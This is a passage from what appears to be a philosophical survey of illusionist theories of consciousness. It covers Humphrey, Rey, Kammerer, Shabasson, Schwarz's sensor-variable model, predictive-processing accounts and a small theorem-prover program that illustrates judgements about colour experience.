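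According to Humphrey, the illusion also leads people to believe they have a self with a rich inner life and to assume that others have one too. This helps them work out what others are thinking and encourages them to value one another's lives. He calls the resulting way of life the "soul niche" and compares entering it to birds taking to the air, which opened up new opportunities even though they could have lived on the ground. He accepts that the soul niche is largely a product of culture and has costs, such as the fear of death.

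Humphrey's main human example is H.D., a woman he studied with two colleagues in the 1970s. She had been blind since childhood, and eye surgery in her twenties partly restored her sight, although the visual part of her brain no longer worked. She could recognize objects and was learning to use her eyes to find her way, but she insisted that she was still blind, and she eventually became depressed. Humphrey thinks the surgery had restored perception without sensation, and that she missed the part of seeing that matters to people.

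Her case suggests that someone can use visual information without the experience that normally goes with it, but it is weak evidence about why she became depressed. Surgery had not given her the sight she hoped for, which might depress anyone. Marcinčinová adds that H.D.'s sense of self was low or even absent, but she could presumably still hear, touch and taste, so it is unclear why missing visual sensations would have had this effect. Illusionists and realists can describe the case equally well. Realists will say that H.D. lacked a felt quality, and illusionists will say that she lacked the brain activity that gives other people the impression of one.

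Marcinčinová considers the objection that an animal without the illusion might still develop a sense of self and learn to predict others. Humphrey agrees that it could to some extent, but thinks its self and its grasp of other minds would be limited. The claim that the illusion makes animals want to live faces a similar objection. Hunger, pain and fear already keep animals alive, and a mouse can run from a cat without being amazed by its own existence. To support his answer, Humphrey would need evidence that animals with the illusion survive or reproduce better than similar animals without it. Such evidence is hard to get because researchers disagree about which animals have the illusion. Humphrey tentatively restricts phenomenal consciousness to warm-blooded animals.

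Illusionists disagree about whether the illusion has any function. Marcinčinová cites a 2022 interview in which Frankish suggests that it is probably a by-product of introspection, and she contrasts this with the views of Humphrey, Dennett and Graziano. Frankish distinguishes what experiences do for an animal from what the illusion about them does. Seeing a snake is useful, but this does not show that it is useful to think that seeing has a private quality.

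Dennett's user illusion helps people communicate and Graziano's attention schema helps the brain control attention, but in both theories the benefit comes from the simplification. The belief in a felt quality could be an accidental result of that simplification, as Frankish suggests. Only Humphrey's theory requires the apparent quality itself to be useful.

In his 2016 article, Frankish was more open to the idea that the illusion of phenomenality has a function. He suggested that its resistance to argument may be a sign of an adaptation built into the brain. This sign is unreliable, because the Müller-Lyer illusion also resists argument, yet misjudging the length of two lines has no obvious benefit and may be a side effect of the way vision usually judges size. The distortion thesis can be true either way, but if the illusion of phenomenality is a by-product, illusionists still need to identify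 the useful process that produces it.

### Phenomenal surrealism

Humphrey has given up the word "illusion" because of his emphasis on what sensations do for people. In *Redder than Red Illusionism or Phenomenal Surrealism?* (2016), he argues that sensations represent a person's relationship to a stimulus, such as how someone feels about salt on the tongue or a thorn in the skin. In his view, that relationship is real and sensations do not misrepresent it. If anything, they present it as "super-real". He therefore calls his view phenomenal surrealism, taking "surrealism" from Picasso, who used it for a likeness more real than reality.

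Humphrey seems to think that phenomenal properties depict how a stimulus affects someone, much as a painter might give a grieving woman a blue face to convey her grief. An illusionist can accept this, because the painting can convey her grief accurately even though her face was not blue. Frankish makes a similar point in a passage that Marcinčinová quotes, saying that Humphrey defends the reality of our relation to stimuli, "not the reality of phenomenal feels themselves". In 2020 Humphrey himself called phenomenal consciousness "a fantasy, conjured by the brain".

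In a commentary published with a Russian translation of Humphrey's article, Gorbachev (2026) takes Humphrey's main idea to be that subjective experience is more real than objective reality, because objective reality contains nothing funny, beautiful or frightening. He thinks this only seems to be an alternative to illusionism, and in his title he calls surrealism illusionism in the language of phenomenal realism. He seems right on the question of whether experiences have phenomenal properties. A joke is funny because of how people react to it, and an illusionist can say so without supposing that the joke has an extra ingredient.

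Surrealism differs from Humphrey's earlier view about where people go wrong. On the earlier view, the ipsundrum misleads introspection as the Gregundrum misleads the eye. If sensations are more like expressive paintings, they need not mislead anyone, and the error begins only when people take the depiction literally and conclude that their experience contains a reddish feel. Gorbachev's classification would then place the error in interpretation, not in the data. Humphrey would also have to explain why nearly everyone takes sensations literally, when few gallery visitors think that the woman's face was blue.

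### Qualities that seem to belong to objects

When people attend to an experience of a tomato, they mostly notice the tomato. The redness seems to be on its skin, just as the hurt of a stubbed toe seems to be in the toe. Some philosophers conclude that experience is transparent, meaning that people who attend to their experiences are aware only of what those experiences represent. Richard Hall's variant of illusionism, which Frankish calls outward-looking, fits this view because it places the illusory colour on the tomato rather than in the experience.

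This version resembles the first half of Pereboom's comparison, in which vision misrepresents surfaces. It does not need an inner monitor to produce the illusion, so a dog that never thinks about its own mind could see its food as having a quality the food lacks.

Hall's version does not quite fit the distortion thesis, which says that *introspection* misrepresents *neural processes*. If vision misrepresents the tomato, introspection might be entirely accurate when it reports that the tomato looks phenomenally red. The mistake about experience would come later, when someone decides that the quality must be in the mind because it is not on the tomato. Frankish also describes a combined version that does fit the thesis, in which introspection first misrepresents a sensory state as having a felt quality and the brain then attributes this quality to the object. He associates this version with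 Humphrey, and Frankish's own proposal that the brain binds introspective information to objects is of the same kind.

Moods are a problem for Hall's version. Boredom seems to feel like something, but it has no surface for a quality to be on. A defender could say that boredom presents the whole world as dull or the body as heavy, but neither seems to capture everything people mean when they say they feel bored.

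### Rey's projection from stable reactions

Georges Rey thinks that people also add qualities in thought. According to Frankish, Rey starts from the idea that stable reactions lead people to suppose that something equally stable lies behind them. For example, a man's continuing concern for his sister encourages him to believe that she has a self that stays the same underneath every change.

Rey applies this idea to pain. People start with what he calls a weak concept of pain, which is defined by what pain does. It is linked to sensory information about a pain's intensity and apparent location, and to the sight of other people wincing or limping. On reflection, people suppose that one simple thing lies behind all of this, something they are aware of when they are in pain and that makes others wince. The strong concept is the concept of this felt quality, and Rey thinks nothing corresponds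 to it.

Rey's theory, unlike Pereboom's hypothesis, explains why people attribute felt qualities to others as readily as to themselves. But supposing a common cause does not make that cause seem like a quality. Doctors who saw the same fever in many patients could suspect a single hidden cause without thinking of it as a felt quality.

An analogy from Rey suggests an answer. He compares people who introspect to a child in a dark cinema who takes the cartoon creatures on the screen to be real. Her visual system does not register the frames as separate pictures, so she sees movement, although no single frame contains any. Theories based on simplification need a case like this, in which failing to detect something produces a new appearance. But the child has seen real dogs and cars move, and her brain is equipped to represent movement, whereas illusionists cannot say that anyone has ever encountered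 a real felt quality.

Evidence from children might help distinguish Rey's account from Pereboom's. If Rey is right, a child should acquire the strong concept of pain only after she can connect her own pains with other people's behaviour. If the misrepresentation is built into introspection, as Kammerer reads Pereboom's hypothesis, she should be inclined to believe in a felt quality as soon as she can introspect. Psychologists could look for this difference in how children of various ages talk about pain, though it would be hard to tell a child who lacks the idea from one who only lacks the words.

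## Distortion by inference and a built-in theory of experience

People readily accept that the Müller-Lyer illusion is an illusion, but someone with a stubbed toe cannot so easily accept that the toe only seems to hurt. They may not even be able to make sense of the idea, since a toe that seems to hurt surely does hurt. The illusion meta-problem, which Chalmers calls the resistance problem, is to explain this difference.

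Any theory on which introspection makes an ordinary kind of mistake has trouble explaining our resistance to the introspective distortion thesis. Kammerer's example of his two hands is a problem for Graziano's theory because we can be strongly disposed to believe something and still easily imagine that it is false. Pereboom says more about the resistance, but Kammerer thinks he does not explain it either.

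### Why the lack of a check is not enough

Pereboom argues that the resistance is weaker than it looks. He borrows a story about a student joining a fraternity. The other members show him a razor, blindfold him and say they are about to cut his throat. He feels something on his neck and takes it for pain, then realizes it is only cold, because they have touched him with an icicle. Most people find this believable, so perhaps they can imagine introspection going wrong after all.

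Kammerer replies that misjudging an appearance is different from having a false appearance. A man may judge a white table to be yellow because the table in that room has always been yellow and he has not looked properly. Or he may judge it to be yellow because a yellow lamp makes it look yellow. The student is like the man who has not looked properly, since he felt cold, expected pain and jumped to the wrong conclusion. Illusionists need a case like the lamp. So Kammerer changes the story so that, for a moment, everything appears to the student exactly as it would if he were in pain, and paying closer attention would not change his mind. Kammerer thinks people will now say the student really was in pain for that moment. He did not survey anyone, but it is hard to react any other way.

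Pereboom attributes the remaining resistance to the lack of an independent check on introspection. People rarely notice its mistakes, so they think that it makes none. Kammerer objects with a thought experiment in which physicists predict a new particle and use all the gold on Earth to build a detector for it. They can never build another, so they cannot check its readings, but they could still easily imagine that it was faulty.

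The philosopher Joseph Levine objected that physicists know how detectors work and how they fail, while nobody knows how introspection works. Kammerer responds by imagining that aliens leave behind a detector for something that human physics does not cover. Nobody on Earth understands the device or can check it, yet scientists who relied on it could still worry that it was broken. Similarly, a woman who remembers dreaming of a blue horse last night can easily suppose that she has misremembered, even though nobody can check and she probably has little idea how memory works. Kammerer seems right that people can imagine a mistake even when they cannot check for one.

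### Kammerer's built-in theory of experience

Kammerer's own explanation is that people think about experience with concepts that rule out an illusion of it. He set out a first version in 2016 and a fuller one in *The illusion of conscious experience*. On this account, people introspect their experiences with the same mental equipment that they use to work out what others see and think. Many psychologists and philosophers believe something similar for independent reasons. Kammerer adds that this equipment is innate, that it works automatically and outside awareness, and that learning new facts does not change it. It includes a rough theory of experience, which he summarizes in four principles:

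1. Things can appear to people, either correctly or incorrectly.
2. They appear because a person is in a certain inner state, which does not depend on what she judges or decides. Such a state is an experience.
3. A thing appears to her if, of all the states of this kind that she could be in, she is in the one that most resembles that thing.
4. An experience of a thing is a state that makes that thing appear to her.

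People could not list these principles, just as most speakers could not list the rules of their grammar, but the principles shape what people find thinkable. Suppose Julie seems to see a red rose. Anyone who thinks this takes her to be in the inner state that most resembles a red rose in front of her. She could be in that state when there is no rose, for instance because she is hallucinating, so an illusion of a rose is easy to understand.

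Now suppose that Julie only seems to have an *experience* of a red rose. By the third principle, she must be in the inner state that most resembles an experience of a red rose. Nothing resembles that experience more than the experience itself, so if Julie seems to have it, she has it. Anyone who thinks with these concepts will therefore find an illusion of experience contradictory, but not an illusion of a rose.

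The same reasoning works in reverse. An experience resembles itself perfectly, so if Julie has one, it appears to her that she has it. People will therefore think that they cannot be wrong about their experiences or fail to notice them, as Descartes and many later philosophers have held. In the 2016 version of his theory, Kammerer assumed that a false appearance of something must feel just like a true one. He later thought that this assumption could look arbitrary, and the resemblance principle lets him derive the result from a more general rule.

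Kammerer thinks the built-in theory is false. In his view, nothing in the brain makes a rose appear by resembling it, so no state is an experience in the sense the theory requires. He points out that people's untaught ideas about physics are also wrong, such as the ideas that vacuum cleaners work by a basic force of suction and that a moving object carries an inner push that keeps it going.

If he is right, people can think about illusionism coherently by changing what they mean by "appear". Kammerer proposes that something appears to a person when she is momentarily disposed to believe in it, regardless of her other beliefs. Someone can have this disposition towards experiences that do not exist without any contradiction. Illusionism would still be hard to believe, but no more baffling than the claim that surfaces lack the simple colours they seem to have. The intuitive meaning is hard to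 set aside, though, and Kammerer does not claim that his definition removes the feeling of absurdity.

He presents the theory as a description of how the resistance could arise and offers no experiments to support it. His best evidence that people find the resemblance principle natural comes from the history of philosophy. Epicurus, for instance, thought that people perceive things through images that resemble them. But philosophers read one another, so their agreement is weak evidence of an innate mechanism.

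### Why a mind might treat experiences as evidence

It is odd for evolution to produce a rule that stops people from imagining a certain kind of mistake, but Kammerer argues in *The meta-problem of consciousness and the evidential approach* that the rule could be a side effect of something useful. A creature that can think "I have evidence for this", as well as "I believe this", can revise its beliefs more flexibly, share its evidence with others, and judge whether their beliefs are reasonable. It can also predict what a rational companion will believe from what that companion has seen.

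Some evidence depends on other beliefs, as when a woman concludes from the date that the shops are closed. But if she sees a red wall, she has evidence that something red is in front of her, whatever else she believes. Kammerer calls such sensory evidence passive evidence, and he thinks "experience" is the everyday name for it.

The woman may also believe that she has this evidence, and her mind must somehow represent what supports that belief. If the support were another belief, or nothing at all, she could think that the wall gives her evidence regardless of her beliefs, but that whether she should accept that she has this evidence depends on them. If the support were a further piece of passive evidence, that would need support too, and so on without end. The simplest arrangement is for the experience to count as evidence of itself.

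The resemblance principle is a simple way to produce this arrangement. If an experience is evidence for whatever it most resembles, it is evidence for both the red wall and itself. The principle also has a side effect of no particular use, which is that passive evidence of an experience can never mislead, because it can come only from an experience of exactly the same kind. Kammerer thinks that this produces the sense of acquaintance, the impression that an experience is directly present and hides nothing. Liu concluded that revelation is probably true because physicalists cannot explain why people believe it. If Kammerer is right, they can explain it, and Liu's argument fails.

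The account also suggests where the reddish feel comes from. According to Kammerer, vision represents red as a simple quality of surfaces, and the built-in theory describes the experience of red as resembling that quality. People who learn physics can accept that the wall's redness is more complicated than it looks, but they cannot accept this about the experience, because the built-in theory implies that experiences are exactly as they appear. The concept of a reddish feel would therefore combine the concepts of red, resemblance and evidence, which people already have. This partly answers Balog's complaint that illusionists cannot say how anyone acquired the concept. But it assumes that vision can represent a simple redness that no surface has, and Balog could ask how vision came to do that.

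Kammerer does not predict that everyone will be absolutely certain of having experiences, since illusionists are not. On his account, people can imagine someone being wrong about experience despite the evidence, but not someone being misled by the evidence, so they can only imagine an irrational person making this mistake. He thinks this is why realists joke that illusionists must be lunatics or zombies.

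### Shabasson's unconscious inference

Shabasson's theory does not require a built-in theory of experience. He starts from three hypotheses about the mind:

- **Introspective opacity:** people cannot learn by introspection how their brains classify their sensory states. They receive only the result.
- **The infallibility intuition:** people feel that they cannot be wrong about these classifications.
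- **The justification constraint:** anyone who judges that something is so also believes, at least tacitly, that the judgement is justified. It would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I have no reason to think so".

Shabasson thinks that people unconsciously infer felt qualities from these starting points. His example is a ripe tomato, but the inference works in the same way for a man who is looking at a red wall:

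1. The wall puts the man's brain into a certain physical state. Another process in his brain detects what kind of state it is, and he becomes disposed to say that he is having a reddish experience.
2. He thinks that he could be wrong about the wall, which might be a white wall under a red lamp. He does not think that he could be wrong that it seems red to him.
3. He takes it that something justifies this judgement. It cannot, as far as he can tell, be the physical state of his brain, because introspection tells him nothing about that. So he infers that some other property is present and justifies it.
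4. This property must differ from the one that would justify a judgement about a green wall. Otherwise he would have no more reason to say "reddish" than "greenish".
5. If the two properties differ, there must be something that each of them is like. They seem to have no parts, so he could not tell them apart by noticing a difference in one part. He therefore takes himself to have grasped each of them whole.
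6. He is not aware of having inferred any of this, so he seems to know the property directly. He concludes that a reddish quality is present to him.

The man does not consciously go through these steps or think of the quality as a justification, but simply finds himself convinced of the conclusion. According to Shabasson, the man's brain contains no inner picture of the quality, and when he attends to the reddish feel he is "contemplating nothing whatsoever". Shabasson's account needs only false beliefs about a feel, whereas Pereboom has to explain how introspection can represent one.

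Step 5 is the least convincing. Someone who hears two sealed boxes rattle differently may conclude that their contents differ without claiming to know what either contains. Shabasson would reply that this is possible only because the contents have many properties, while a simple quality can't be partly known. But the man could also conclude that two unknown simple properties justify his judgements. Shabasson rules this out by arguing that it would be arbitrary for the man to judge that two simple things differ unless he took himself to have compared them. This is too strong, because the fact that they justify different judgements already gives the man a reason to think they differ.

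### Why the quality seems ineffable, private and simple

Shabasson argues that if people represented a reddish feel in any detail, they could describe what they represented, even if it did not exist. Unicorns and leprechauns do not exist, but anyone can say how they differ. People are convinced that they vividly grasp the reddish feel, yet they cannot describe it. The feel seems ineffable because they blame language for this failure, when there is nothing for them to describe.

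Privacy has a similar explanation. The man at the wall cannot tell whether red looks the same to his neighbour, and he concludes that each of them has a quality the other cannot inspect. But neither represents what the quality is like, so they have nothing to compare. The quality seems simple because nobody represents it as having parts. Shabasson could use this explanation of simplicity earlier, since step 5 assumes that the quality seems simple.

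People can still tell the supposed reddish and greenish qualities apart. According to Shabasson, they associate one with tomatoes and the other with grass, they are ready to act differently in the two cases, and their brains classify the underlying states differently. These associations may not seem enough to explain the vividness of red. Stoljar's objection to Pereboom, that believing a toothache hurts seems different from feeling it hurt, applies fully to a theory that explains the apparent qualities of experience entirely through beliefs.

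Shabasson gives a more unusual account of the hard problem, on which people fail to represent what felt qualities are, rather than representing them as non-physical. As a result, no explanation seems to fit, including one in terms of a soul. If someone proposed that a particular non-physical property *is* the reddish feel, people could still imagine that property without the feel, as they can with a brain state. He suspects dualism seems more satisfying only because dualists have never proposed anything so specific.

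### Comparing the two theories

Shabasson also has an answer to the meta-problem. People think it extremely unlikely that they live in a simulated world like the one in *The Matrix*, but they can imagine it because nothing they regard as certain rules it out. But the non-existence of felt qualities contradicts a conclusion they have unconsciously drawn from premises they regard as certain. He adds that someone who learns that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal can picture them that way, while an illusionist offers nothing to picture in place of the reddish feel.

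This answer depends on the infallibility intuition, which is already close to what the meta-problem asks illusionists to explain. Shabasson suggests that people have the intuition because they cannot check their introspective judgements and have no tendency to try. The man can look at the wall again, but this gives him a new experience and does not test his judgement about the old one. Pereboom made a similar suggestion, and Kammerer's detectors are a problem for both. Shabasson can say that the physicists would at least be inclined to inspect their machine. He also writes that his theory needs only the intuition, whatever its cause. That protects the theory but leaves the meta-problem partly unsolved. In *Bayesing qualia*, Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson (2019) offer an alternative, arguing that a brain which works by inference may come to represent some of its intermediate conclusions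 as especially certain.

Kammerer answers the meta-problem more directly, since his built-in theory makes the illusion contradictory, but he assumes much more about what is innate. People would have to be born with a concept of experience and a rule about resemblance that nobody has independently shown to exist. Shabasson's account requires a brain that hides its workings, a general demand for reasons, and a module (a largely self-contained mental system) that produces the infallibility intuition. Only the module is specific to introspection. He thinks the illusion is an inevitable side effect of introspection, and that no creature could classify its own sensory states as we do without it.

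Neither theory offers much hope that people could unlearn the illusion. In the final version of Shabasson's theory, no information can change the unconscious inference, which makes the illusion rich. Kammerer classified the theory as sparse, which might suggest that the illusion could be unlearned, but Shabasson replies that Kammerer was working from an early draft. A brain scan that proved the man wrong might weaken his *belief* that he is infallible, but not his feeling that he is. Frankish is more hopeful, and thinks the realist intuition may weaken if illusionist research succeeds. On either theory, research could at most help people accept illusionism while they still find realism intuitive.

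Several kinds of evidence could help to decide between the two:

- **Non-physical explanations.** If Kammerer is right, people resist physicalism because physics contains nothing like the simple quality that experience seems to have. A theory that included such qualities should therefore satisfy them. If Shabasson is right, a detailed theory of this kind should leave them just as puzzled as neuroscience does.
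- **Passing thoughts.** A woman who thinks of Paris for a moment may feel that she cannot be wrong about having done so, and she has no way to check. Shabasson's reasoning suggests that she should infer a felt quality of thinking about Paris. Philosophers disagree about whether thoughts seem to have such qualities. If they do not, Kammerer has the better explanation, because a thought is not evidence from the senses.
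- **Understanding other minds.** Kammerer thinks that people introspect with the equipment that they use to understand others. Damage to it should therefore change how experience seems to them, whereas Shabasson has no reason to expect this. The test would be difficult, because the damage might also affect how well they understand the questions.

Evidence about how common the intuitions are bears on both theories, since an innate mechanism should produce much the same intuitions everywhere. *No Problem* (2019) reports a cross-cultural study and challenges the assumption that people in general think there is a problem of consciousness. Irvine, who doubts that the hard problem is genuine, argues that differences in how widespread and important the intuitions are should constrain any solution to Chalmers's meta-problem.

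Shabasson replies in advance that people may have intuitions about felt qualities without knowing it, and that it usually takes a thought experiment to reveal them. This is reasonable, since few people have considered whether their neighbours see colours as they do. But it makes both theories harder to refute. Researchers would have to lead people through the thought experiments without suggesting the answers. Kammerer's evidence that illusionism seems absurd consists largely of his own reactions and those of other philosophers, such as Galen Strawson, who has called such views "crazy".

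### Whether the belief might simply be true

Realists can explain the resistance in fewer steps. If people are directly acquainted with their experiences, an experience cannot appear without being there, so the illusion is impossible, which is why people cannot imagine it. Kammerer accepts that this explains the resistance "quite naturally". Illusionists have to deny that people are acquainted with their experiences and then explain why it seems so obvious that they are.

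Not every realist can appeal to acquaintance to explain why people cannot imagine introspection going wrong. Some hold that introspection works more like perception, with one brain state monitoring another, and they also need an explanation. Realists who believe in acquaintance have to explain how it affects what people think and say. "She believes that the wall is red because it is" is a good explanation only because scientists know how red walls affect eyes and brains. Nobody has a similar account of how acquaintance with a pain leads someone to insist that the pain is real. Realists must also explain why people seem to be acquainted with their pains but not with their hopes. Kammerer explains this by the difference between evidence from the senses and other evidence.

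Chalmers's worry that beliefs about consciousness would be true only by luck applies here too. In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Mørch defends a version of realism on which felt qualities have causal powers of their own, and reports that Chalmers thinks this may avoid the problem. If the hurt of a pain makes people say they are in pain, their reports are not true by luck. But Mørch then has to fit these powers into what scientists know about the causes of speech, which illusionists do not have to do.

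Kammerer's account of introspection does not by itself imply that experiences lack felt qualities, and he only recommends combining it with illusionism. Realists could therefore accept a psychological finding that people use his resemblance rule. But they could no longer cite the apparent absurdity of illusionism as evidence for realism, because people who use this rule would find illusionism absurd whether or not it was true. If careful research found neither this rule nor anything else that would have the same effect, acquaintance would better explain why people resist illusionism.

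## Formal models of a system that would believe it has phenomenal states

Kammerer and Shabasson describe informally how a mind might come to believe that it has felt qualities. Others have tried to be more exact by specifying what information a physical system receives and how it reasons, then working out what it would conclude about its own states. If it would conclude that they have private, indescribable qualities, the system's conclusion can be explained without such qualities.

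### Why an agent would need a special variable

Schwarz (2019), in *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, starts from a problem facing any system that has beliefs and acts on them. Simple animals respond to each stimulus with a fixed movement, while more complex ones use stimuli to update an internal model of the world. Updating the model is difficult because a stimulus is only a pattern of activity in nerve cells, and different things can cause the same pattern. A white surface under red light can affect the eye in the same way as a red surface under white light, and an oddly shaped stick in the same way as a snake.

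Always settling on the most common cause is a bad rule for an agent. Suppose a woman leaves a snake-like stick in some grass and later comes back to check whether someone has taken it. She is confident that the grass contains either the stick or nothing like a snake. If she sees a snake-like shape, she should conclude that the stick is still there, even if someone has removed it and a real snake has crawled into its place. A passer-by who sees the same shape should be more careful.

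The agent therefore has to combine the stimulus with what it already believes. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, applies when an agent becomes certain of something. But the agent in the grass cannot be certain either that there is a snake or that there is a stick. It could perhaps be certain of a description of its own nerve activity, but most animals have no beliefs about nerve cells, and Schwarz thinks updating on such descriptions would be very inefficient even for animals that did.

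The usual solution in artificial intelligence is to add an extra variable to the agent's model, which Schwarz calls a sensor variable. Each kind of stimulus sets it to a particular value, whatever else the agent believes. The agent becomes certain of that value and uses it to revise its other beliefs. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule covers learning from uncertain evidence, but it does not determine how far a stimulus should shift the probabilities, which depends on what the agent already believes, as in the stick example.

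### A worked example

Suppose an agent sees a tomato in poor light and gives a probability of 0.5 to its being red. The sensor variable can take the value R or some other value. R is only a label for one setting, which the agent does not define in terms of tomatoes, light or nerve cells. The agent expects R with probability 0.9 if the tomato is red and 0.3 if it is not. Before any light arrives, there are four possibilities:

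| | Sensor value R | Another sensor value |
|---|---|---|
| The tomato is red | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| The tomato is not red | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |

Light from the tomato then sets the variable to R. The agent discards the right-hand column and rescales the left-hand one so that its entries add up to 1, which raises the probability that the tomato is red to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If the agent had known that the lamp overhead was red, it might have expected R with probability 0.9 from a green tomato too, and the probability would then have stayed at 0.5.

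After the update, the agent is certain of R, because it has discarded every possibility in which the variable has another value, but it is still unsure about the tomato. R therefore plays the role that many philosophers give to the reddish feel, which they think the viewer cannot be wrong about even if she is wrong about everything in front of her.

R also seems distinct from every physical fact. None of the four possibilities had a probability of zero, so the colour of the tomato did not settle whether R would occur. The same goes for facts about the agent's body. If the stimulus involves the release of glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use as a signal, the agent can be certain of R without knowing whether glutamate is present. If it later learned from neuroscience that the two always occur together, its model would link them by a law but keep them as two variables, much as a dualist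 thinks that pain and the firing of nerve fibres are two things joined by a law of nature. The agent could still conceive of a physical duplicate of itself in which the variable had a different value (the inverted spectrum) or did not exist (the zombie).

### From the variable to the puzzle

A robot may use sensor variables to steer around furniture, presumably without finding them mysterious. According to Schwarz, the puzzle arises when a system starts to theorize about its own perception. It would then be inclined to judge that perception gives it direct access to special facts that are only contingently related to physical ones. If it noticed that other systems resembled it, it would probably attribute such facts to them too and conclude that it could never know what their experiences were like.

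The model would need some refinements to fit human vision. An eye with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, has 10^1,000,000 possible patterns of activity, more than any brain could store. The visual system therefore has to compress its input into edges, shapes and colours, and the sensor variables would record the compressed result. This result should also make its likely cause easy to read off, because the brain has to react quickly, for example when a rock seems to be flying at someone's head. Schwarz suggests that the brain may even reuse the sensory values in its model of the world, and so represent the tomato itself as having a colour defined by them.

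These refinements may explain an intuition that points away from dualism. Schwarz can conceive of a world in which seeing a red flower feels the way burning one's fingers feels in ours. But he finds this much stranger than a world with different laws of physics, as if pain belonged with injured fingers. If sensory states take a form that suits their usual causes, the pairing will not seem arbitrary.

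Chalmers groups the proposal with others that appeal to immediate knowledge, and objects that people also know their own beliefs immediately without being puzzled by them. A possible answer is that beliefs are settings of the ordinary part of the model, which describes the world, and only sensory input requires an extra variable that doesn't describe the world. It is harder to explain why R should seem like a quality. The agent could report that R is close to the value for orange, far from the value for green, and hard to describe further, but a set of distances might not seem *reddish* to anyone.

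Schwarz thinks the appearance of special non-physical properties is an illusion, but he does not think consciousness is one. He imagines a community of purely physical people whose language has a sentence for the setting that burnt fingers produce. A man who says this sentence after burning his fingers has followed the rules of his language, and Schwarz, if pressed, would call the sentence true. In a stricter sense, he thinks it is neither true nor false, because it does not represent the physical world as being any particular way. He thinks "I am feeling pain" works roughly like this in English.

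If that is right, introspection does not misrepresent the brain when it reports a pain. The mistake comes from interpreting the variable as a description of an extra part of reality, and people can correct it in their considered beliefs. Schwarz remarks that a system with such a variable might even write an article advising others against dualism.

### Qualities as inferred causes

*Bayesing qualia*, by Andy Clark, Friston and Wilkinson, treats qualities as part of what the brain infers about the world, whereas the sensor variable in Schwarz's model does not describe anything in the world. The article relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its guesses about the causes when the predictions fail. These guesses form a hierarchy, with simple features of the input near the bottom, redness and pain in the middle, and things like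 tomatoes and other people's plans near the top.

*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) summarizes how the puzzle of consciousness is supposed to arise. Brains evolved to treat some mid-level guesses as almost certain because doing so was useful, but these guesses leave open what lies behind them. *Designs on consciousness*, an article about literature and predictive processing, repeats an example from Clark, Friston and Wilkinson in which people see a fountain and assume the liquid is water without checking that it isn't vodka. As people's models of the world became more sophisticated, they realized that appearances can mislead, and they learned to hold the mid-level guess fixed and vary the explanation. Because the guess stays the same under every explanation, it can easily seem independent of them all, and people come to regard it as a special inner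 quality that physics leaves out.

The two models explain certainty differently. Bayes' rule requires Schwarz's agent to be certain of R, whereas Clark, Friston and Wilkinson rely on the biological claim that evolution made brains especially confident about redness and pain. This makes their account more open to counterexamples. If confidence is what makes a sensation seem to have a quality, a sensation that someone cannot identify should seem to have less of one. But a woman who cannot tell whether a faint sensation on her arm is an itch or a tickle usually has little doubt that she feels something.

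*Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures in deep predictive processing systems* (2023) changes the account in a way that would help here. On this version, the brain's confident guess about a quality comes with an equally confident guess that an experience is arising. The brain learns "experience" as one more construct because it helps to predict the brain's own lower-level guesses. The woman could then be unsure about the itch but sure that she is having an experience.

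The change also brings the account closer to what Chalmers thinks a solution to the meta-problem needs. For him, the core of the hard problem is how anyone experiences redness, rather than redness itself. He suggests that a robot with a model of itself might represent its complicated causal connection to a red square as a simple relation of "seeing" or "awareness". It would do this because the details are unavailable and mostly useless, which is also why vision represents complicated surfaces as having simple colours.

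Clark, Friston and Wilkinson say their view is in one sense a "revisionary kind of qualia realist" position, since the brain infers colours and sounds much as it infers dogs, cats and vicars. They accept that qualia are an illusion if the word means raw data from which the brain starts, but they do not call themselves illusionists. Isaac and Michael, two members of an online philosophy forum, drew opposite conclusions from their article. Isaac thought it explained why people believe in qualia they do not have, as a neuroscientist might explain out-of-body experiences without thinking that anyone leaves their body. Michael asked whether the theory also implied that there are no dogs or cats.

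Michael's reading is closer to the article, but the comparison with dogs does not make the article's position realist. When the brain infers a dog, the inference is correct only if there is a dog. If the brain infers a simple redness and nothing has it, the inference is wrong, and strong illusionists can agree with that. The article also identifies qualia with the mid-level states themselves. Those states exist, but a state that represents redness need not be red, just as a state that represents a dog need not be a dog.

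### A program that cannot name its own colours

Colour puzzles people more than shape does, though they are as sure that a tomato looks red as that it looks round. In 1990 Chalmers suggested that this is because the visual system preserves information about shape well but heavily recodes information about colour. On this account, the systems for thought and speech receive only the result, so people can tell red from green but have no access to how they do it. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes a program, written by Buck Shlegeris, that implements a simple version of this idea. Muehlhauser chose the theories behind the program.

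The user can type two kinds of command. With the first, the user tells the program that it has "experienced" a colour, given as a number from 0 to 255. Red is 20, a very similar shade is 21, and the numbers form a circle, so 255 is next to 0. The program stores the colours in order. The second kind of command is a question, which the program passes with its rules to Z3, a theorem prover. The program answers "yes" if the rules imply the statement being asked about, "no" if they imply its opposite, and "I don't know" if they allow both.

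Z3 receives only the differences between the stored numbers, and nothing that would explain why the numbers themselves are missing. Suppose the colours are 20, 25 and 140. The program correctly answers that the first is more similar to the second than to the third, because the differences are 5 and 120. When asked whether the first colour is 20, it answers "I don't know", although its rules imply that every colour has some definite value. This is roughly the position of a person who insists that red looks a particular way but can only say that it is closer to orange than to blue.

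Adding 100 to 20, 25 and 140 gives 120, 125 and 240, and the differences stay the same. So two agents can agree about which colours are similar even if their values differ. Z3 shows that the rules don't settle whether any two agents must have the same experience of a given hue. Muehlhauser counts this as the judgement that an inverted spectrum is possible.

The program also returns the judgement that nobody can be mistaken about their own experiences. Its rules are based on the first version of Kammerer's theory, on which an illusion of experience is contradictory, so this result mainly confirms that the principles have the consequence Kammerer says they have. The inverted spectrum result is more interesting because it did not require a separate rule. It follows from the belief that other agents experience the same relations between colours, together with the lack of access to their values.

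But the program is not under an illusion about its colours. Its rules imply that the first colour has a definite value, and it does, since the number 20 is stored in memory. A physicalist who thinks the reddish feel is a real property of the brain could use the program to illustrate that view. Muehlhauser acknowledges that the program would illustrate illusionism better if it were clearly mistaken in judging that agents cannot be wrong about their experiences, but he and Shlegeris decided not to do the extra work this required.

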